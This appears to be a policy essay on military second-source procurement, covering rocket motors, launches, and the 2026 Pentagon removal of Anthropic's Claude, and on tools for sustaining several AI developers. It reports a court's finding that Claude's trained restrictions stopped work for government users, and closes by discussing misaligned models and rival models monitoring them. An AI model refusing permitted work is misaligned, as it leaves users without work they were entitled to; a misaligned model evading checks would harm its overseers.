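- Northrop must supply motors to competing missile makers on terms that do not favor its own missile business. This covers delivery and technical help as well as price.
- A firewall must keep competitors' confidential information from its missile designers.
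- The Pentagon appoints a compliance officer, who can inspect records and question employees.

The compliance officer can check some of this fairly easily, for example by comparing the prices and delivery dates Northrop quoted to its own designers with those it quoted to a competitor. Effort is much harder to check. If a motor engineer thinks of a way to extend a missile's range and mentions it only to Northrop's designers, no record will show that the competitor missed out.

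The conditions soon faced a difficult test when the Air Force wanted Boeing and Northrop to compete to build its next intercontinental missile. Boeing withdrew in July 2019. It said that owning a motor maker gave Northrop an unfair cost advantage, and that Northrop had taken months to agree on how to protect Boeing's information. The FTC began investigating whether Northrop had complied with the conditions. In 2020 Northrop, the only bidder, won a development contract worth $13.3 billion. The conditions had at least failed to convince Northrop's main competitor that the contest was fair, though Boeing had its own reasons to blame the merger and could have bought motors from Aerojet.

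When Lockheed tried to buy Aerojet for $4.4 billion, it too offered to keep supplying its competitors, but this time the FTC sued. Lockheed dropped the deal in February 2022, a month after the suit. The FTC had become more skeptical of conditions like Northrop's, and the industry had changed. Aerojet was now the only large motor maker that did not belong to a missile company, so after the sale Raytheon would have had to buy its motors from a competitor.

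In 2023 the FTC let L3Harris buy Aerojet for $4.7 billion without conditions. L3Harris makes electronics and other military equipment but is not a leading builder of complete missiles, so it had little to gain from withholding motors from Raytheon or Lockheed.

Blocking Lockheed's bid therefore kept an independent supplier for the missile makers. But it did not end Aerojet's late deliveries.

### Paying for factories and newcomers

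The largest government investments in rocket motors, the $216 million for Aerojet and the $1 billion for L3Harris's missile business, have gone to the established supplier. Anduril, a newer weapons company that had bought a small motor maker, received $14.3 million from the Pentagon in January 2025 to expand its production.

The military has good reason to fund an established company, which already has qualified motors and trained workers and can be expected to deliver more missiles within a year or two. But the money also makes the military more dependent on that company, and may discourage investors from backing its competitors.

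The $1 billion investment also gives the government a financial interest in one of the suppliers it is choosing among. If it gives a large order to another motor maker, its investment may lose value. A Senate version of the 2027 defense bill would protect missile manufacturers' equity stakes, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

Several newcomers are trying to enter the rocket motor market. The Navy has paid Anduril, Ursa Major and X-Bow to develop motors for its Standard Missile family, and Lockheed and General Dynamics agreed in 2024 to make motors together in Arkansas. But a company has to qualify separately for each motor, so passing the Navy's tests for a ship-launched missile would not make Anduril a second source for the Javelin.

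In its 2025 strategy, the Department of War also promises to deal directly with the makers of important parts instead of leaving this to prime contractors, starting with munitions parts such as rocket motors. It proposes longer contracts, guaranteed purchases and cheap loans to give suppliers steadier work. These measures could help a newcomer more than a grant, because a new factory is worth little without orders.

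The Pentagon's two-source rule, called the two-to-production standard, is in a memo that accompanied the strategy. Under a draft quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), programs must keep "at least two qualified sources for critical program content" at the appropriate level of the system "through initial production", unless the armed service's acquisition chief waives the requirement. Officials have a lot of freedom because they can grant waivers and choose the level, which might be a whole missile, its motor or a single part.

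The draft also calls for programs to separate design from production, so that another manufacturer could help raise output in an emergency (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*). In the final memo, the Pentagon gave officials 180 days to write guidance on the two-source rule (Inside Government Contracts, *From DAS to WAS*, 2025). The guidance was therefore due in May 2026, and in February a briefing published by the Aerospace Corporation (2026) still listed it as work to be done.

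Schwartz (2026), in *Department of War Acquisition Reform*, notes that the strategy's ideas are not new. The two-source rule of the 1980s was also stricter because it came from Congress, and a law is much harder for a later defense secretary to undo than a memo.

Congress may give second sources more practical help through data rights. According to Field, by July 2026 the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defense bill both made government purpose rights the default, though the Senate's version was narrower. This default would let the Pentagon share more drawings with second manufacturers. Field also reports that lawmakers worry the Pentagon is not using the powers Congress has already given it.

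Companies that sell to the Pentagon without much competition usually have to hand over certified data on their costs. Under the strategy, the department wants to relax this requirement as competition grows, because it expects competition to control prices. This could work against the military. Two suppliers with guaranteed shares may compete very little, as the bidding for split awards showed, and officials without cost data would find it hard to tell whether they were competing.

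### Survival without improvement

The table compares the four tools, using the rough estimates above.

| Tool | Cost to the government | How soon it works | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing orders (destroyers) | Perhaps $500 million on ten ships | At once, if both suppliers are already producing | Two yards with separate owners, building one design |
| Reserving shares (launches) | Perhaps $2.3 billion on 54 missions | At once for existing suppliers, but years for a newcomer | Different rockets with separate owners |
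| Policing mergers (rocket motors) | Little public money | About a year | Separate owners |
| Funding capacity (rocket motors) | From $14 million to $1 billion for each company | About two years for an existing supplier, and longer for a newcomer | Factories, and sometimes new companies |

Policing mergers is the cheapest method, but it can't create a supplier or give one enough work. The other three methods can keep a company in business, but they may also let it stop improving.

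From 2006 until SpaceX qualified, ULA had almost all of the military's large launches and received an annual payment for staying ready. It was very reliable, which mattered a great deal because a satellite could cost more than $1 billion. But it had little reason to cut its prices or replace its rockets until SpaceX could take orders away from it.

Guaranteed work may also contribute to delays at the shipyards, because a yard that delivers late can still expect a share of the next contract. By October 2025 the Navy had ordered 97 Arleigh Burke destroyers and received 75. The remaining 22 equaled 11 years of orders at two ships a year. Guaranteed work is certainly not the only cause, since the yards have had trouble hiring workers and the Navy has changed the design.

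A government can reduce this risk by guaranteeing only part of each order, as the Navy did with the Tomahawk, and letting newcomers compete for the rest. It has a harder time punishing a supplier it needs to keep. In 2003 the Air Force took seven launches from Boeing and gave them to Lockheed after finding that Boeing had Lockheed's confidential documents. Boeing's rocket business was already short of commercial customers, and the penalty left it with even less work. Three years later it became part of ULA.

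The Space Force has been gentler with ULA. It moved the Vulcan's launches to SpaceX but, according to Smith, intends to give ULA some of SpaceX's later missions so that each company ends up with as many launches as before. This should help ULA survive, but it also means the Vulcan's problems will have delayed ULA's military work without reducing its share.

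## What happened when the Pentagon depended on one AI model?

The Space Force tried to keep ULA in business despite the Vulcan's failures. In 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, although its classified systems had come to rely on Claude alone. Replacing Claude took about seven months.

### Four agreements, one working model

Claude is Anthropic's large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with four developers of such models: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026, *Order on Cross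 Motions for Summary Judgment*), and the other three reportedly had the same ceiling. The agreements did not commit the Pentagon to spending the full amount.

The Pentagon nominally had four suppliers, but Claude was the first of their models on its classified networks. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, software run by Palantir that the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence.

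This head start was hard to match quickly. The Pentagon's security agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret projects, and contractors had built Claude into their own products. A competitor with only an agreement was much like a missile maker that has a contract but has not yet qualified.

### Two limits on use

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

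Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic was not the right one.

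The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the software it buys for any lawful purpose, without added restrictions from the supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also worried that Anthropic might interfere with operations. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either restriction.

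Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January 3 mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

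On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from military work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Hegseth also said that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from".

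Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies that already relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal determination he signed on March 3 was narrower and covered military purchases.

Negotiations continued even then. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. On March 5 or 6 (accounts differ), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

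### One lawsuit for each law

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and different courts review actions taken under each, so Anthropic brought two cases. The cases had different outcomes partly because the laws define the risk differently.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A provision on military purchasing that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
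| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's actions on March 26 | Declined to suspend the exclusion on April 8 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down an installed model, or see what military users ask it. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

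The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

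The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no access to installed models, but the majority pointed out that the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic would shape each of them through training. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim that had succeeded in California, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

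Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because the law lists it after words such as "sabotage". But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

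The evidence about Claude's refusals is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. One case the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the majority's point about future versions doesn't depend on that case. A buyer that needs regular updates has to trust the company that trains each new version, even if the company has no access to the version already installed.

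The D.C. Circuit's ruling left the Pentagon's exclusion in force. The split between the courts had a similar effect in April. Contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work at that time but could use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported. Other government agencies could also keep working with Anthropic.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

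### Seven months to switch

The removal order set a deadline at the beginning of September. In June, three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth was right in February that other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon, but their models were not ready to replace Claude.

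On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" had moved off Anthropic and that the Pentagon would finish by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all of Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved "months ago". It isn't clear whether he meant 90% of systems, users or tasks.

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, according to a BBC report retold in Korean in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon missed its deadline for the move because so many systems contained Claude.

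Public accounts name few of the tasks the Pentagon had to rebuild apart from intelligence analysis on Maven, but the California court's order shows why the work was slow. Before the Pentagon installs a new version of Claude, it and the cloud companies that host the model test the new version's security. Evaluators then give the model realistic tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. A competitor's model would presumably need at least as much testing.

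Contractors then have to adapt their own software. Suppose a contractor's program uses Claude to list every ship mentioned in 500 intelligence reports, along with each ship's position, in a fixed format. Another model might find the same ships but write the positions in a way the contractor's mapping program can't read. The contractor would have to rewrite its instructions to the model and test the whole process again. Trade associations told the California court that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

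The Pentagon had time to find a replacement, an advantage over a military whose only missile supplier fails. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. An installed model also keeps working even if its maker stops supplying new ones, so it serves as a kind of stockpile.

But this stockpile loses value quickly because competitors keep improving their models. Michael said that the leading model changes every month and perhaps every week. A missile may still be useful after ten years in storage, but a military that used the same AI model for one year could fall well behind an opponent that kept updating.

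### What Michael and the users thought

Michael told reporters that depending on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute. He asked what would have happened if the Pentagon had relied on Google's Gemini, or some other model, and that model had fallen behind. His main reason for wanting several models was therefore to have the best one available, rather than to protect against a supplier that stops delivering. To benefit when a better model appears, the Pentagon must be able to switch within weeks, whereas a backup can be useful even if switching takes longer.

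Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. This is weak evidence about the models' quality, because Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to present the change as a success. He was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a version of Claude that the Pentagon was removing, so some of the improvement may have come from using a newer model.

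Officials who spoke to Vincent anonymously had mixed views of GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at work that staff had not run through AI at least once. Another, who paid for Claude at home, said it took 20 minutes there to do what took four hours on government systems.

Most of that difference may have come from GenAI.mil's restrictions rather than from Claude. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect its models to other software, build agents that carry out tasks, or use AI inside an email inbox. Those restrictions would have slowed Claude down too.

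### Which models the Pentagon uses now

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was added in December 2025, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026. All three models are approved for sensitive unclassified information but need separate approval for classified work.

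| Developer | Pentagon agreement | On GenAI.mil | On classified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Never | Removed by October 2026 |
| Google | July 2025 | December 2025 | In testing in June 2026 |
| OpenAI | July 2025 | August 2026 | In use on Maven by September 2026 |
| xAI | July 2025 | August 2026 | In use on Maven by September 2026 |

OpenAI and xAI waited more than 13 months after their agreements for their models to appear on the Pentagon's main unclassified platform. A government that wants a working backup has to pay for approval and integration, as well as sign contracts, before it needs the backup. The Pentagon could have run a second model on Maven in 2025 for even a small part of the work, then given it more when the dispute began.

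Adding a model may now be easier. A Pentagon official told Vincent that the department was building its systems to prevent "AI vendor lock". If contractors design their software to work with three models, a fourth should be cheaper to add than the second was. This could also help smaller AI companies, although a newcomer that had to wait 18 months for a security clearance, as Anthropic did, might run out of money before its first classified order.

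### A shorter list of suppliers

The Pentagon gained working alternatives in 2026, but it removed a leading developer from its list. If the best model changes as often as Michael says, it may sometimes be Anthropic's, which the Pentagon will be unable to use. Parts of the government evidently saw this as a drawback. In April, after Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it, despite being part of the Pentagon. In early September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, treats this as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

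The exclusion may also affect how the remaining suppliers behave. A second source normally gives the buyer more bargaining power, but the Pentagon went further and tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with the supplier it was leaving. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than its $200 million agreement was worth. To avoid a similar loss, another developer might accept terms it considers unsafe or decide not to sell to the military.

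The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, expects the D.C. Circuit's ruling to create uncertainty for technology companies that want to work with the military (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). So far this has not deterred the largest developers, since Google, OpenAI and xAI all expanded their work with the Pentagon. Smaller companies might be more cautious because they have less money to fight a designation in court.

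Adding models also does little to reduce the military's dependence on the companies that connect them to its data. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems that the military used to analyze data. If Palantir raised its prices or Maven stopped working, the Pentagon could have three good models and still lose much of its ability to use them. Ownership is a concern too, because Grok's developer is now part of SpaceX, which the military also depends on for most of its launches.

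Replacing one company with three does not make the Pentagon less dependent on private industry as a whole, so it will not satisfy people such as Mullins, who want the government to play a larger part in producing what the military uses. The Pentagon still relies on its suppliers to train each new model, and they could object to the same military use. Hegseth told Anthropic that the other companies had never raised its concerns, but some of their employees share them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

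## Which procurement tools could keep several frontier AI developers in business?

The Pentagon was able to replace Claude in 2026 because private customers and investors had already paid other companies to build similar models. If those customers and investors stopped paying, a government that wanted several developers to survive would have to support them itself. It could borrow methods from weapons buying, but many of these work only for a large customer, and governments buy a tiny share of what frontier AI developers sell.

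### Who has made the comparison

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal) warns against relying on a few dominant companies as "national champions". It proposes that the government own some data centers and models, and regulate private developers somewhat like public utilities. It also argues that decades of contracting out have left the government with too little expertise. On that view, paying to keep several private developers in business might just prolong the government's dependence on them.

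In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) comes closer to arguing for second sources. Corrigan fears a "digital monoculture" in which a few developers offer nearly identical products with similar weaknesses, and lists government purchasing among the tools that could prevent it. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand are more concerned with security. In October 2026, they introduced a bill that would give the largest AI contractors new reporting duties.

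The table pairs weapons-buying tools with their nearest AI counterparts. The pairings are original analysis, except that Corrigan also lists antitrust enforcement.

| Weapons-buying tool | Nearest AI counterpart | What it offers a struggling developer |
|---|---|---|
| Build-to-print | A licence to run one developer's model on another company's servers | Some licence fees |
| Form, fit and function | Common interfaces, and tests that any model can take | A better chance of winning orders |
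| Split award | Dividing the government's tasks among several models | Guaranteed orders |
| Alternate engine | Paying a trailing developer to stay near the frontier | Money for research and training |
| Merger review | The same | Independence, if it can pay its bills |

### How each tool would work

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. A second company with a copy of both could offer the same model. It would need suitable chips and skilled engineers but would not have to learn to manufacture anything. Like a second factory, the second company would protect the government against a failure at the first company's data center, but not against a flaw in the model.

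A licence would also do little to replace a bankrupt developer, since running a model does not teach a company how to train the next one. The government could require developers to deposit their training code and research records with a third party, who would release them if a developer closed. Another company could then try to continue the work, though it would probably need to hire many of the closed developer's researchers.

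Corrigan gives some evidence that forced licensing can help newcomers. AT&T's 1956 antitrust settlement opened more than 7,800 patents to other companies, and economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 percent. But AT&T could still fund its research from its telephone monopoly. An AI developer that had to share its main product with competitors would have less reason to spend billions on a successor.

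Common interfaces would let a contractor change models without rewriting its software. The government would also need its own tests. For example, it could collect 2,000 old intelligence reports for which analysts already know the right answers, ask every new model the same questions about them, and give a small part of the work to any model that did well. This would be fairly cheap, and it would address the delay that left the Pentagon in 2025 with four agreements but only one model working on its classified systems. However, it would also make a struggling developer's model easier to drop.

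A split award would stop agencies from dropping a developer entirely. The Pentagon might send 60 percent of a task to one model, 25 percent to another and 15 percent to a third, and reset the shares every three months. Splitting the work should cost less than it does with missiles, because a model gets most of its ability from training rather than from handling government requests. But a guaranteed share would weaken price competition, as it does with missiles.

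The government could also pay a trailing developer directly to train a model it could not otherwise afford. The Air Force got its second fighter engine cheaply because General Electric already had a suitable engine to adapt. By the same logic, supporting a developer that already has researchers and computers would be much cheaper than creating a new one.

The value of this funding depends on what the developer builds. According to Corrigan, the leading American companies have concentrated for years on ever-larger language models. Paying a trailing company to do the same would provide a backup but few new ideas. A government that wants competing ideas might do better to fund a smaller company with a different approach. Corrigan also cites research suggesting that competition encourages innovation only up to a point, after which profits become too thin to pay for it. The government therefore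 has no reason to preserve as many developers as possible.

Merger review would work much as it does for weapons makers. A cloud computing company that trains its own models has the same conflict of interest that Northrop had when it sold rocket motors to rival missile makers. Regulators could forbid the cloud company to buy another developer, or make it offer computing to competitors on equal terms.

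But a developer can become dependent on a competitor without any merger. Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude, yet Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Blocking a merger also doesn't give a developer money. If it is about to run out, regulators may have to choose between letting a competitor buy it and letting it close.

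### The government as a customer

The table shows the two leading developers' results for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and its loss figure from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. OpenAI's spending is its revenue plus its loss.

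| Developer | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating spending ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | 17.5 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | 20.9 | 10.9 |

The revenue figures are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made by its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share in some of these channels, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

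The Pentagon is a very small customer for frontier AI developers. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much in little more than a day, and OpenAI in less than two days.

The government spends much more than this on AI overall. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) found that the money agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives the 2024 figure as $355 million, but the 966 percent increase it reports fits $675 million. Even if the entire $7.2 billion had gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, it would have equaled only about a quarter of their combined revenue for those three months.

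Most government spending on AI probably goes to companies that do not train frontier models. Those with the most contract value include Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton, which build systems for the government. Some of them buy models from the frontier developers, so the developers earn more from government work than their own contracts suggest, but nobody has published a figure for this income.

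Federal spending could grow a great deal. If agencies used every option in their current contracts, they would spend $91.8 billion, almost 99 percent of it on defense. If they spent this evenly over ten years and a quarter of it went to four frontier developers in equal shares, each would receive about $570 million a year, less than Anthropic earned in four days.

The government's share of AI developers' revenue may even be shrinking. Federal AI commitments grew about elevenfold in two years, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in one year. The military lost its influence over chip makers in the same way, as their commercial sales outgrew its purchases.

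### Can orders fill the gap?

A small customer could still save a developer that was just short of breaking even, but it would do much less for one with a larger shortfall. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of fixed costs for each generation of its model, mostly research and training. After paying to run the model, it earns $8 billion from its other customers, leaving it $2 billion short. If the government orders $800 million of services at a 25 percent margin, that contributes $200 million, or a tenth of the shortfall.

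If *F* is the fixed cost, *M* the margin earned from other customers and *m* the margin on each dollar of government orders, then

$$\text{orders needed to break even} = \frac{F-M}{m}$$

In the example, this is $8 billion, ten times what the government wants to buy. The government would spend much less by ordering the $800 million of services it needs and giving the developer the other $1.8 billion as a grant.

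Ordinary purchasing is therefore a poor way to keep a frontier developer in business, but it might work for a smaller company. A firm that made a specialized model for analyzing satellite images, with fixed costs of $100 million, could survive on government orders alone. So could many of the contractors that connect models to military data.

Real gaps can be far larger than the one in the example. At a 25 percent margin, OpenAI would have needed almost $44 billion of extra orders to cover its third-quarter loss. It did not need those orders because investors were willing to cover the loss in the hope of later profits. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, so it was in no danger either.

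Investors can change their minds, though. Landymore writes that in October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. If investors stopped paying for losses of this size, the government could not replace them by buying more AI and would need a rescue program with its own budget.

A government order might help a developer more than the order's size suggests if it persuaded other customers that the developer's model was secure and reliable. Government action can also do a developer a lot of harm. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures against it could cost it far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth.

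Governments also have powers over developers besides purchasing. Export controls, for example, can stop a developer from selling a model abroad. Anthropic warns in its share-sale prospectus that government actions and attitudes could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). These powers can force a company to change its behavior, but they do not fund its next model. Uncertainty about how officials will use them might even deter investors.

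### The cost of a second developer

A second missile factory costs money mainly because each factory gets less practice, whereas a second AI developer is expensive because it has to repeat much of the first developer's research and train its own model.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and another $10 billion to run for all its users. If two developers each build a model and split the users, the cost of running the models stays about the same, but the development cost doubles, raising the total from $20 billion to $30 billion. Some of the repeated research is useful, because two teams may discover different things. Licensing the first developer's model to a second company would avoid the second $10 billion in development, but the government would still have only one model.

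The government would not have to pay the whole $10 billion. In the earlier example, private customers covered $8 billion of the developer's fixed costs, whereas a second missile factory usually has no customers except its own government and perhaps a few foreign ones. Revenue from private customers is the best economic argument for supporting a second developer, but it also makes the government's cost depend on a market it does not control. If the developer lost a quarter of its private business, the $2 billion gap would become $4 billion.

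The cost of training a model with a given level of ability may also fall. Suppose it fell by two-thirds in a year. A developer could then build a model as good as this year's $10 billion model for about $3.3 billion next year. But its competitors might spend another $10 billion on something better, and the developer would have to spend a similar amount to keep up. So falling costs would help a government that only needed a usable backup much more than one that wanted two developers at the frontier.

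The leading developers are not planning to spend less. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, to be paid over up to two decades. Prices are also falling. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic could absorb this because its customers were using Claude much more. A trailing developer might have to match the lower prices without a similar rise in usage.

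A government can correct a bad choice within months because developers replace their models quickly. The F-35's second engine would have needed decades of spare parts and software support. An AI model that is retired after a year or two has no such costs, and a developer that falls behind can compete again with its next model.

The disadvantage is that the government would have to keep paying. If a new generation arrived every year, a $1.8 billion grant for each one would total $9 billion over five years. Analysts expected the F-35's second engine to add roughly that much in costs, in 2006 dollars, over more than half a century.

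Slow testing would waste part of this money. If a model is competitive for 12 months and approval takes six, the government can use it for only half of its competitive life. Agencies could avoid some of the delay by approving a developer's security and hosting arrangements once, then testing only what changes in each new version. This would probably be the cheapest improvement available, and it would help agencies even if no developer needed rescuing.

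### Rules that exist and rules that lawmakers have proposed

The main American rules and proposals on buying AI would do more to help agencies switch developers or supervise the ones they use than to keep developers in business.

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to avoid becoming locked in to one supplier. In its memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, it recommended contract terms that let an agency move its data and models elsewhere. These terms resemble a form, fit and function approach. However, the memo does not cover national security systems, so it would not have helped the Pentagon replace Claude on its classified networks. It also does not guarantee any developer an order.

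The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has drafted a contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the revised version (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). One of their concerns was that it might exclude open-source AI, which companies other than the developer can run on their own computers. Excluding it would leave agencies with fewer models to switch to, and remove those easiest to move between hosts. The clause sets conditions for selling to the government, so it could help a developer survive only indirectly, for example by excluding its competitors.

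The Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt introduced in December 2024, came closer to addressing the number of suppliers. It would have required the Pentagon to hold competitions for cloud computing and AI models, and to favor arrangements that work with several cloud companies. Smaller developers might win more orders this way, but the best-funded developer could still win every competition because the bill did not reserve a share for anyone else.

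The bill from Banks and Gillibrand aims instead to expand the Pentagon's oversight. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights, and any suspected incident that affected the availability of their technology. They would have to certify this information at least every 90 days and report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

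These duties might give the Pentagon earlier warning that it needed to switch developers. They would also help it judge the risk of licensing a model to several hosts, since each copy gives thieves another target. They would not fund a second developer or make it easier to switch to one. The $100 million threshold should spare most small companies the paperwork, although a company just below it might hesitate to accept a larger order.

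The Pentagon has done more to widen its choice of suppliers through its own agreements. In May 2026 it signed up eight companies to provide AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of these are better known for chips, software or cloud computing than for frontier models, so the Pentagon did not gain eight separate sources of frontier models. The agreements give developers a chance to win orders, but an unused agreement provides no money to pay researchers.

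Civilian agencies have focused on low prices. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that the GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates software deals for the whole government, had saved more than $1.6 billion by August 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. These deals let agencies try several models at almost no cost, but each new government user adds to the developer's losses. A rich company can treat those losses as marketing, while a struggling one may not be able to afford them.

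## Would several developers protect against a failure their models share?

Apart from concerns about prices and late deliveries, a government might want several AI developers in case one developer's model turns out to be misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from what its makers intended. Models from other developers might then limit the damage, much as a second engine design can keep part of a fleet flying.

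### What independence is worth

No developer can yet guarantee that a new model is aligned, so each might produce a misaligned one. Other developers' models could then detect the problem by checking the misaligned model's work, or take over its tasks, as other models took over Claude's at the Pentagon. They could also refuse if it needed their help to do harm. But this requires at least one other capable model that doesn't have the same problem.

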